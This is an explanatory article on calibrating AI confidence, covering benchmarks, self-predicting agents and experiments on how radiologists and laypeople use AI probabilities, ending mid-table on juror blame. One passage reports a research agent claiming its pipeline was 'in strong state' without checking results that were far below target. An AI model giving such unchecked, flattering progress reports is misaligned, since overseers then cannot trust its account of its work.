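Temperature scaling is a common alternative that adjusts all the figures with one number, the temperature, which the developer chooses using cases kept out of training. It divides the logarithm of the odds by the temperature, so a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A stated risk of 90% is odds of 9:1, which become 3:1, or 75%. The four risks become 25%, 40%, 60% and 75%, and the ECE falls from 10 points to 3. The two lower figures are still about 5 points too high, because temperature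 scaling pulls every risk towards 50% and can't shift them all down. Platt scaling can also shift them all down, because it fits a second number.

Both methods normally keep cases in the same order, so neither makes a system better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. One measure of that ability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher stated risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. The AUROC for the 100 patients is 75% both before and after recalibration, compared with 50% for random guessing.

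### Calibrated but uninformative

A system that gave every woman in the mammogram study a 0.76% risk of cancer, the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated, because 0.76% of them had cancer. But it couldn't help decide which exams a radiologist should read, because no threshold can separate women who all have the same score.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) points out that an AI with no information about individual cases can be calibrated only by giving the base rate every time. An AI with perfect information gives only 0% and 100%. Between these extremes, a calibrated system with more information gives more varied assessments. A purchaser should therefore ask both whether a system's figures are calibrated and how widely they vary.

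The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination. Giving all 100 patients the base rate of 42% would score 0.244, worse than the original overconfident system at 0.206 and the system with corrected figures at 0.195. The base-rate system and the corrected one both have an ECE of zero.

Calibration also does not prevent errors. A chatbot that correctly answers 60% of the questions on which it states 60% confidence is well calibrated, but it still gets the other 40% wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* notes that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it does. Preventing those errors requires someone to withhold or check answers when confidence is low.

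### Subgroups and new populations

Errors can also cancel out between groups of patients. If a system gives 100 people a 30% risk and 30 of them have the disease, the curve has a point exactly on the diagonal. But suppose 50 of those people are over 60, and 20 of them have the disease, compared with 10 of the 50 younger people. The true rates are then 40% and 20%, so the system's figure is too low for the older group and too high for the younger one. Only a separate curve for each group would show this.

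A calibration curve can also be wrong for a new population. Suppose a system is calibrated at a hospital where half of the patients have a disease, and it reports a risk of 80%, or odds of 4:1. At a clinic where 10% have the disease, the odds before seeing the evidence are 1:9 instead of 1:1, so the same evidence gives odds of 4:9, or a risk of 31%. A developer who knows both base rates can make this correction, but it is valid only if the clinic's sick patients resemble the hospital's sick patients and the same is true of the healthy ones.

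Language models face a similar problem when questions differ from those used to train or adjust them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* measured confidence by averaging the figures a model stated whenever it gave its most common answer. The ECE was 17.6 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training for calibration lowered these to 9.7 and 18.2, so the model was still slightly worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions than it had been on familiar ones before that training.

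### From confidence to precision and the false omission rate

A calibrated system's stated risks are enough to calculate its precision and false omission rate at any threshold:

precision = average stated risk among flagged cases

false omission rate = average stated risk among cleared cases

If a system is calibrated, about 12 of every 20 patients with a stated risk of 60% have the disease, so adding up the stated risks in any group gives the expected number of sick patients.

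With the corrected figures for the 100 patients and a threshold of 50%, the system flags 20 patients at 60% and 20 at 75%. The average is 67.5%, and 27 of those 40 patients had the disease. It clears 40 patients at 20% and 20 at 35%, for an average of 25%, and 15 of those 60 had the disease. The original, overconfident figures would have given a precision of 80% and a false omission rate of 17%. A hospital that calculated error rates from uncalibrated confidence would therefore overestimate the reliability of both the system's flags and its all-clears.

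Because the false omission rate is an average, it understates the risk for cases near the threshold. A patient with a corrected risk of 35% gets the same all-clear as one with 20%, and both might be told that 25% of all-clears are wrong. The relative gap is larger when most cleared cases carry very little risk. If a screening programme flags everyone above 2% and its false omission rate is 0.2%, a woman at 1.9% has nearly ten times the published rate.

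Mirai's results show the same effect, although its scores are not probabilities. Bernstein and colleagues reported how many cancers the simulated policy would clear at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.20. Subtracting one set of counts from the other gives the risk for cases that score between those thresholds.

| Mirai score | Exams | Cancers | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 41,127 | 49 | 0.12% |
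| Above 0.05, up to 0.20 | 44,093 | 174 | 0.39% |
| All cleared exams (0.20 or less) | 85,220 | 223 | 0.26% |

A woman in the middle row has about three times the risk of a woman in the top row, and women just under 0.20 probably have an even higher risk. The 0.26% describes the policy well, but few of the women it covers have exactly that risk.

### Benchmarks of stated confidence

Tests from 2026 show that good calibration on one set of questions does not guarantee it on another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions in four categories: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, words at particular places in well-known books, and "unknowable" facts such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. The models chose one of four answers and stated the probability that it was right. Guessing at random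 and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A model that was 100% confident every time and wrong on 37% of the questions would score about the same. Flash-Lite was one of the newest Google models in the test, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

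ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as the best-calibrated model, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, which means its stated figures were consistently too low. The scoring also affected the ranking. If a model refused to answer, the researchers recorded a random answer with 25% confidence, and most refusals came from models that declined to quote copyrighted books.

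The same model's results are very different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 extremely difficult academic questions. Scale AI calculates each model's calibration error on the exam from its stated confidence, using a formula that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. In results from February 2026, which the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces, Opus 4.6 answered 34% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the other top model on ConfidenceBench, had an error of 50%. Errors this large mean that both models were far too confident.

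Some of the overconfidence arises because the test's creators kept questions that leading models of the time had answered wrongly, so the set contains many that look easier than they are. An investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, also suggested that around 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that confidently gave the right answer to one of those would lose points. These two problems can't fully explain an error of nearly 50%. Both tests cover models that developers have since replaced.

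### Declining to answer

Some benchmarks measure a model's confidence by whether it answers or declines, rather than by the confidence it states. A model that can tell when it doesn't know an answer should decline to give one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from October 2026, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. In November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The improvement is probably larger than it looks, since the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

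The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including those where the model declined to answer. Combining the published figures gives a rough breakdown for two of the leading models.

| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
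| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | about 69% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 knew more of the answers but usually guessed when it did not know. A user who reads that its hallucination rate is 69% could easily think that most of its answers are wrong, but only about 24% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its overall score was at most 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

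A model that declines to answer less often can give more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes this change from Mythos 5 on factual questions, with a net score that was slightly lower, within the margin of error. Developers also use the word "hallucination" for different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for the company's previous model, but the benchmark appears to cover false claims about what the model can do. That result can't be compared with a test of factual recall.

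### Agents that predict their own success

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task, such as fixing a bug in a large program, in many steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that an agent's confidence at each step should be the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The chance that the next step is correct is harder to define, because several actions may lead to a solution.

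Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested agents' predictions of success on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, one agent wrote a fix and other agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. One gave its estimate before the work began, another after reviewing the finished fix, and a third after looking for bugs in it.

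| | Tasks solved | Average prediction on reviewing the fix | AUROC, before work began | AUROC, on review | AUROC, after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident and could barely tell successes from failures. For each model, estimates made beforehand ranked tasks slightly better than estimates made after seeing the finished fix, although no single difference was statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one example, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because it might not be able to find the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent saw a sensible-looking fix and estimated 82%, but the fix failed.

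Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 42 points to 30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 37 to 24 for Opus 4.5. It lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates about equally for successful and failed fixes. Platt scaling reduced that model's ECE to 1 point without the bug search, but couldn't improve its AUROC of 0.58. After such a correction, a manager would see calibrated estimates clustered around 35%, which would help little in choosing which fixes to check. With the other two models, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more for failed fixes than for successful ones, so it may have added information.

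The agents also became less confident as they worked, but their confidence fell about as much on tasks they went on to solve as on those they failed. The average estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was too low. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

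*ResearchGym* (2026) describes similar optimism in agents doing AI research. One agent wrote that its pipeline was "in strong state" when its average result was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was trying to beat. It made these statements after changing code or starting a job, without checking whether the change had worked. Developers have released much more capable models since these tests, and a higher success rate would bring results closer to the predictions even if the predictions stayed the same.

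### Probability forecasts

Forecasting tournaments test probabilities on events that have not yet happened, so a model can't have memorised the answers. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, and most did worse than they would have by giving the base rate. The survey of forecasting agents reports that models designed to reason at length had higher calibration errors on such markets, because the extra deliberation raised their confidence without adding evidence. On ConfidenceBench, by contrast, GPT-5 scored better with standard or high reasoning effort than with low. More reasoning can help a model find the answer to a calculation but may help little when the answer depends on future events.

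AI forecasters have improved quickly since 2025. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

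ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in past tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

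A bot can score well in a forecasting tournament even if its underlying model is poorly calibrated. The score also depends on how well the bot tells likely events from unlikely ones, and developers often correct the forecasts before submitting them. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and set a minimum and maximum probability. Someone who asks a chatbot for a probability gets none of these corrections unless the developer has built them in.

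Football forecasts show calibration more directly. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven model versions gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and the calibration curves broadly followed the diagonal. But the curves use the average of the seven models' probabilities, which could hide differences between the models. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four leading agents made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

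The models in *LLM-SoccerArena* also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. Their favoured outcome happened in 49.8% of the forecasts with the lowest ratings and 73.1% of those with the highest. The ratings were therefore useful for deciding which forecasts to trust more, but they were not probabilities of being right.

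## What laypeople and experts do with stated confidence

The probability that an AI's answer is right is extra information, so people who combine it correctly with their own evidence should expect to do at least as well as if they saw only the answer. In experiments, both experts and laypeople often fail to combine the two correctly.

### Radiologists with AI probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, and others with the patient's clinical history, an AI's probability that each abnormality was present, or both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Before they started, the radiologists read about its past performance, looked at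 its output for 50 example patients and passed a comprehension test.

Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers used the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did, with an AUROC of 0.85. Perfectly combining the AI's estimate with a radiologist's would have raised the AUROC to 0.88.

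Showing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' average performance, although it shrank the gap between their own probabilities and the AI's by 18%. They also took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave an abnormality a probability below 20%, and worse when it gave one between about 20% and 60%. Probabilities above 80% were too rare for a firm conclusion. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, but those who were already confident that nothing was there did worse with it. The harm therefore came mostly from uncertain predictions, which one might have expected radiologists to disregard.

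### Two errors in combining evidence

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs. It works in log odds, where independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

final log odds = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (radiologist's own log odds)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its output should multiply the odds. A radiologist who combined everything correctly would have b and d both equal to 1, but the estimates were 0.26 and 0.88, respectively.

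The low value of b shows the first error, underweighting the AI. If the AI's output should multiply the odds of an abnormality by 10, a radiologist who gives it a weight of 0.26 multiplies them by only 1.8. This wastes information, but it can't explain why some readings got worse, because adjusting too little in the right direction is still better than not adjusting at all.

The second error is to treat the AI's evidence as independent of one's own, although both come from the same image. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow, so the radiologist has learned nothing and should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent will count the shadow twice. Going from a base rate of 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by 3.9, and applying that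 factor again to the radiologist's own odds of 3:7 gives a probability of 62%.

With the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88, the radiologist in this example would say 40%, which is still too high but much closer to 30% than 62% is, because the first error partly offsets the second. Training that only persuaded radiologists to give the AI more weight could therefore make some of their readings worse.

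Double counting can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist's own estimate is 60% and the AI gives the same image 30%. The AI's lower figure should normally reduce the estimate, but 30% is three times the base rate, so a radiologist who gives it full weight as separate evidence would raise the estimate to 85%. The real radiologists made a milder version of this mistake. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities on average than they did without it, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

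Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, and measured how the average error actually changed.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Moves the right way, but possibly too far | 52% | +3.2 points |
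| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero, which matches the flat average.

The researchers inferred the two errors from a statistical model that was not in their pre-registered plan. They leave open whether radiologists reason badly or just have a mistaken idea of how the AI works. They checked one rival explanation, that fear of lawsuits makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. It fits less well, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was there.

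Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They split the effect of AI assistance into the information it adds to what a person already knows and the distortion from how the person uses it. On this view, a slightly less accurate AI could be a better assistant if it provided more information that the person didn't already have. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy suggests building such systems by training AI on information that people aren't already focusing on. The researcher also proposes training people to reason about several pieces of evidence at once, but concedes that this is hard.

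Underweighting may fade as radiologists get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs without giving probabilities. They rejected 30% of its flags at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all. Patient mortality did not change. Rejections may have fallen because radiologists had learned how reliable the flags were, or because they had stopped checking so carefully.

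### Laypeople checking facts

Two economists who worked on the radiology study also ran a fact-checking experiment. In its first stage, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, earned 35 cents for every correct answer and could search the web. Participants saw each statement alongside a probability that it was true, from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers had calibrated the probabilities, explained this to the participants and tested whether they understood it. Participants also saw the right answer after every statement.

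Participants were right 73.5% of the time. If they had simply followed the AI, answering "true" whenever its probability was above 50%, they would have been right 73.3% of the time. But the accuracy curve, which plots participants' accuracy against the AI's probability, shows that participants and the AI did well on different statements.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy from following the AI |
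|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 65% | 67% | 65% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People contributed most when the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, which is uninformative. When it gave a chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They did take its confidence into account, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a 50% chance. Spending less time on near-certain statements is reasonable if one then accepts the AI's answer, but these participants still overruled it too often.

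The loss of effort did little damage by itself. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it made people's own judgment noticeably less accurate only for statements the AI rated as probably false. Combining the evidence badly mattered more, and accounts for at least 7.7% of the participants' wrong answers. The figure is a minimum because the researchers compared participants with a formula that used only the AI's probability and the participant's stated one, and the participants may have known more than that.

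### Distrust of the AI or faith in oneself

In both experiments, people gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment, but for different reasons. The radiologists gave their own evidence about the right weight and the AI's far too little. The fact-checkers gave the AI nearly the right weight, at 0.8, but gave their own evidence too much, at 1.6.

The two mistakes can lead to almost the same answer. Suppose the base rate is 50%, a person's own evidence points to 70% and the AI's independent evidence points to 20%. Combining the two correctly gives 37%. The radiologists' weights give 60% and the fact-checkers' weights give 56%, so both groups would answer "yes" when the answer is probably "no".

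The fact-checkers' overconfidence also showed in their answers. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the slight neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points.

One suggested explanation is that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is plausible but untested, because neither experiment compared professionals and amateurs on the same task. The experiments also differed in other ways. The fact-checkers knew that the AI was calibrated and saw the right answer every time, which may have taught them how far to trust its figures. Their own judgments overlapped little with the AI's,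 so they had less opportunity to count the same evidence twice. The researchers also used different methods to estimate the weights.

What a developer should disclose depends on the cause. The AI's track record might help users who undervalue the AI, but users who overvalue themselves may need to see their own. Evidence on the second approach is mixed. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports an experiment that brought people's confidence in their own answers closer to their real accuracy. When they and the AI disagreed, they then sided more often with whichever was more confident. But they didn't agree with the AI significantly more or less often overall, or change how often they switched to its answer.

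Self-knowledge seems to matter for experts too. In the radiology study, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI on average, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This is slightly at odds with the idea that professionals already know their own abilities.

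### Exact probabilities, coarse signals and automation

In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. In two of those arrangements, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people judged only the rest. The accuracy figures for those two include the AI's decisions.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
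| People judge everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, and people judge the rest without it | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, and people see the exact probability for the rest | 74.9% |

The three-level signal did as well as the exact probability. Agarwal and colleagues call it a stoplight, but participants saw percentages instead of colours. Each percentage (24%, 57% or 81%) was the average for a band of statements. The result therefore shows that users can do without fine detail, but not that red, yellow and green would work equally well. Within each band, people's accuracy rose or fell with the AI's probability in almost a straight line, so showing everyone the average makes them a little less accurate on some statements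 and a little more accurate on others, and the two roughly cancel.

A simpler signal can lead to more accurate decisions than the exact score. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve the loans they expected to be repaid. Some had no AI, some saw its exact score, and others saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, this signal amounts to a recommendation to approve or refuse. Specialists who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score. Thresholds of 30% and 70% worked less well.

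Showing a specialist less information can help. For example, a specialist with a mildly unfavourable impression of a loan application may refuse it after seeing that it scored 55%. If the same specialist sees only "above 50%", which is also true, the score could just as well be 90%, so they are more likely to make the better decision and approve the loan.

It was the better decision because the specialists' own impressions added nothing useful once the AI's score was known. The fact-checkers, by contrast, could search the web, and they easily beat the AI when its probability was near 50%. A bare "probably true" would have hidden the cases where their own work was most useful. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an above-or-below signal would be best in their experiment too if the only aim were to make people follow the AI. Whether to show a recommendation or a probability therefore depends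 largely on whether the user knows anything that the AI does not.

Users may also prefer less detail. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let the specialists choose, more than half preferred a binary signal or no AI over the full probability. Those who wanted the binary signal were willing to give up over a third of their per-case bonus to get it.

Letting the AI decide its confident cases improved accuracy more than any change to the display. In the fact-checking experiment, the most accurate arrangement let the AI decide statements to which it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. Showing people its probability for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the radiology study. For airspace opacity, a clouding of the lungs, they calculate that most patients should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few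 to a radiologist who sees the AI's probability. If a missed diagnosis is serious enough, radiologists should handle about half the cases, mostly without the AI. If radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own correctly, many more cases should go to both.

However, automation depends on accurate confidence from the AI. The fact-checking figures were calibrated on the same collection of statements that participants judged. That calibration may not hold in a hospital with different patients, where nobody would be reading the cases the AI was confident about.

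The case for showing probabilities to a human judge weakens as AI improves, because people who overrule the AI too often lose more accuracy when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which got 86.4% of a sample of the statements right alone with web search. If people saw its calibrated probabilities and made every decision, accuracy would be an estimated 83.0%. With the best division of labour, people would judge 14% of the statements and the AI the rest, and accuracy would reach an estimated 86.7%, barely above the AI alone. These estimates assume that people would respond to a probability from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

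### Telling users that the confidence is wrong

The fact-checkers had calibrated figures, but many systems state too much or too little confidence. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice. In the first of two experiments, 126 people guessed which city a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence figure, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

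Only 29% of people with an underconfident AI and 26% of people with an overconfident one noticed that its stated confidence was off. Most thought it was about right. People followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more right advice from the underconfident one. As a result, the miscalibrated AIs raised people's accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a well-calibrated AI.

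In the second experiment, the researchers helped another 126 people during a practice phase by telling them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, showing them whether each answer was right, and reporting its overall performance afterwards. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but they also lost trust in its answers, although it was still right 70% of the time. People with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, and their final results were no better than those of people who got no help.

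Because Li and colleagues provided all three kinds of help together, we can't tell whether the statement about calibration caused the distrust. But a user who hears that an AI is overconfident still doesn't know whether its "80%" means 75% or 55%, and may ignore the figure to be safe. A developer with the data to issue this warning can usually recalibrate the figures instead, so that users don't have to correct them.

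With enough feedback, people can partly correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The numbers of dots were equal, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every group. The best rule was to believe the overconfident AI only when its confidence was above about 75%, and the underconfident AI whenever its confidence was above about 25%.

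| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people had adjusted to confidence figures that were too high or too low almost as well as to the standard ones. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of the group that saw it never really did. Li and Steyvers estimate that participants initially assumed an AI stating 50% confidence would be right about 65% of the time.

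The experiment gave people nearly ideal conditions for learning. A perfect observer could have used the AI's confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones 97% of the time. Participants also had no evidence of their own to combine with the AI's, so they couldn't make the radiologists' second error. Radiologists, who rarely get such quick feedback, will learn much more slowly.

Neither experiment showed users a calibration curve. Published studies that do are hard to find, so it isn't known whether laypeople or experts could use a curve to correct a stated confidence figure, or whether seeing one would cause the same distrust as the warnings did.

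### When the person and the AI disagree

A user needs the AI's confidence most when the AI's answer differs from their own. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied such disagreements in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players. Each team played with two AI systems, chosen from 16 built by entrants in an open competition. These systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have since been superseded. On some questions, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation before choosing a final answer.

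When the team and the AI disagreed, stated confidence was hardly better than chance at predicting who was right. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI said carbon with 93% confidence, and the other said nitrogen, the correct answer, with 87%. The two systems had different designs, so their confidence figures were not on a common scale. Confidence can also look informative over a whole set of questions because it is high on easy ones, which the team would have got right anyway.

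The players still handled the advice well. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer and gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI one 1.7% of the time. But when one AI repeated the team's own mistake, the team passed up a correct alternative 64.5% of the time. People may take an AI's agreement as independent confirmation even when the same clue has misled both.

Showing probabilities may also add little to showing the answer alone. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people difficult visual puzzles, selected so that the AI was right on 60% of them. People without AI solved 25%. The groups that saw the AI's answer, either alone or with an explanation, a heat map or probabilities for every option, solved between 54% and 61%. The group with probabilities scored highest and rated its display the clearest,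 but with 20 people per group, its lead in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

### Explanations and confidence in words

When an AI states its confidence in words, a display can define each phrase as a probability range. The radiology study did this for the radiologists' own answers, using terms common in their reports: "highly unlikely" for under 10%, "very unlikely" for 10–30%, "unlikely" for 30–50%, "possible" for 50–70%, "likely" for 70–90% and "highly likely" for 90% or more. Few people would guess that "very unlikely" means a higher chance than "highly unlikely", or that "possible" means more likely than not, so a chatbot that used such a scale would need to show the numbers too.

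A fluent explanation can make people more confident even if it contains no statement of confidence. In a separate experiment with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues showed the AI's answer to each visual puzzle first and its explanation afterwards. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. Seeing the explanation, either a written rationale or a heat map, barely changed accuracy (49%) but made people more confident in their choice.

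Explanations worked much better on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues again chose questions so that the AI answered 60% correctly, and showed each kind of display to 20 people.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Kept a correct AI answer | Corrected a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
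| Probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the group with the model's explanations did better than the AI would have done alone, probably because a reader can check an argument about a logic question step by step, while a written account of a visual pattern is harder to test. Even so, this group left more than half of the model's wrong answers uncorrected.

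The trivia tournaments support the same interpretation. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But the features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations, differed from those that predicted whether the AI was right.

These experiments compared explanations with percentages, not with hedges such as "I think" or "probably", so they don't show how people respond to a chatbot that sounds unsure. An alternative to percentages and hedges is to explain the source of the uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes work on explaining in words why a fact-checking model is uncertain. Telling readers that two news reports contradict each other lets them check the reports, which they can't do if they learn only that the model is 60% sure.

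## How disclosed error rates change blame

Error rates can also matter after a decision has gone wrong, when others judge whether the person who used the AI was at fault. A radiologist who overruled a correct flag may look less careless to a juror who knows that half of the system's flags are false.

### A mock-jury experiment

Michael Bernstein, who also led the mammogram study, tested this with colleagues in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Participants read about an invented lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two versions. In one, a radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, and the delay in treatment led to the patient's death.

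Of the 1,334 American adults who took part, 652 read about the bleed and 682 about the chest abnormality, which was lung cancer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five accounts of what an AI had found. Everyone then answered yes or no to the question "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?", as quoted in Xi and Shroff (2025), *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. The next table shows the share who answered no, siding against the radiologist. Its figures come from *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

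| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
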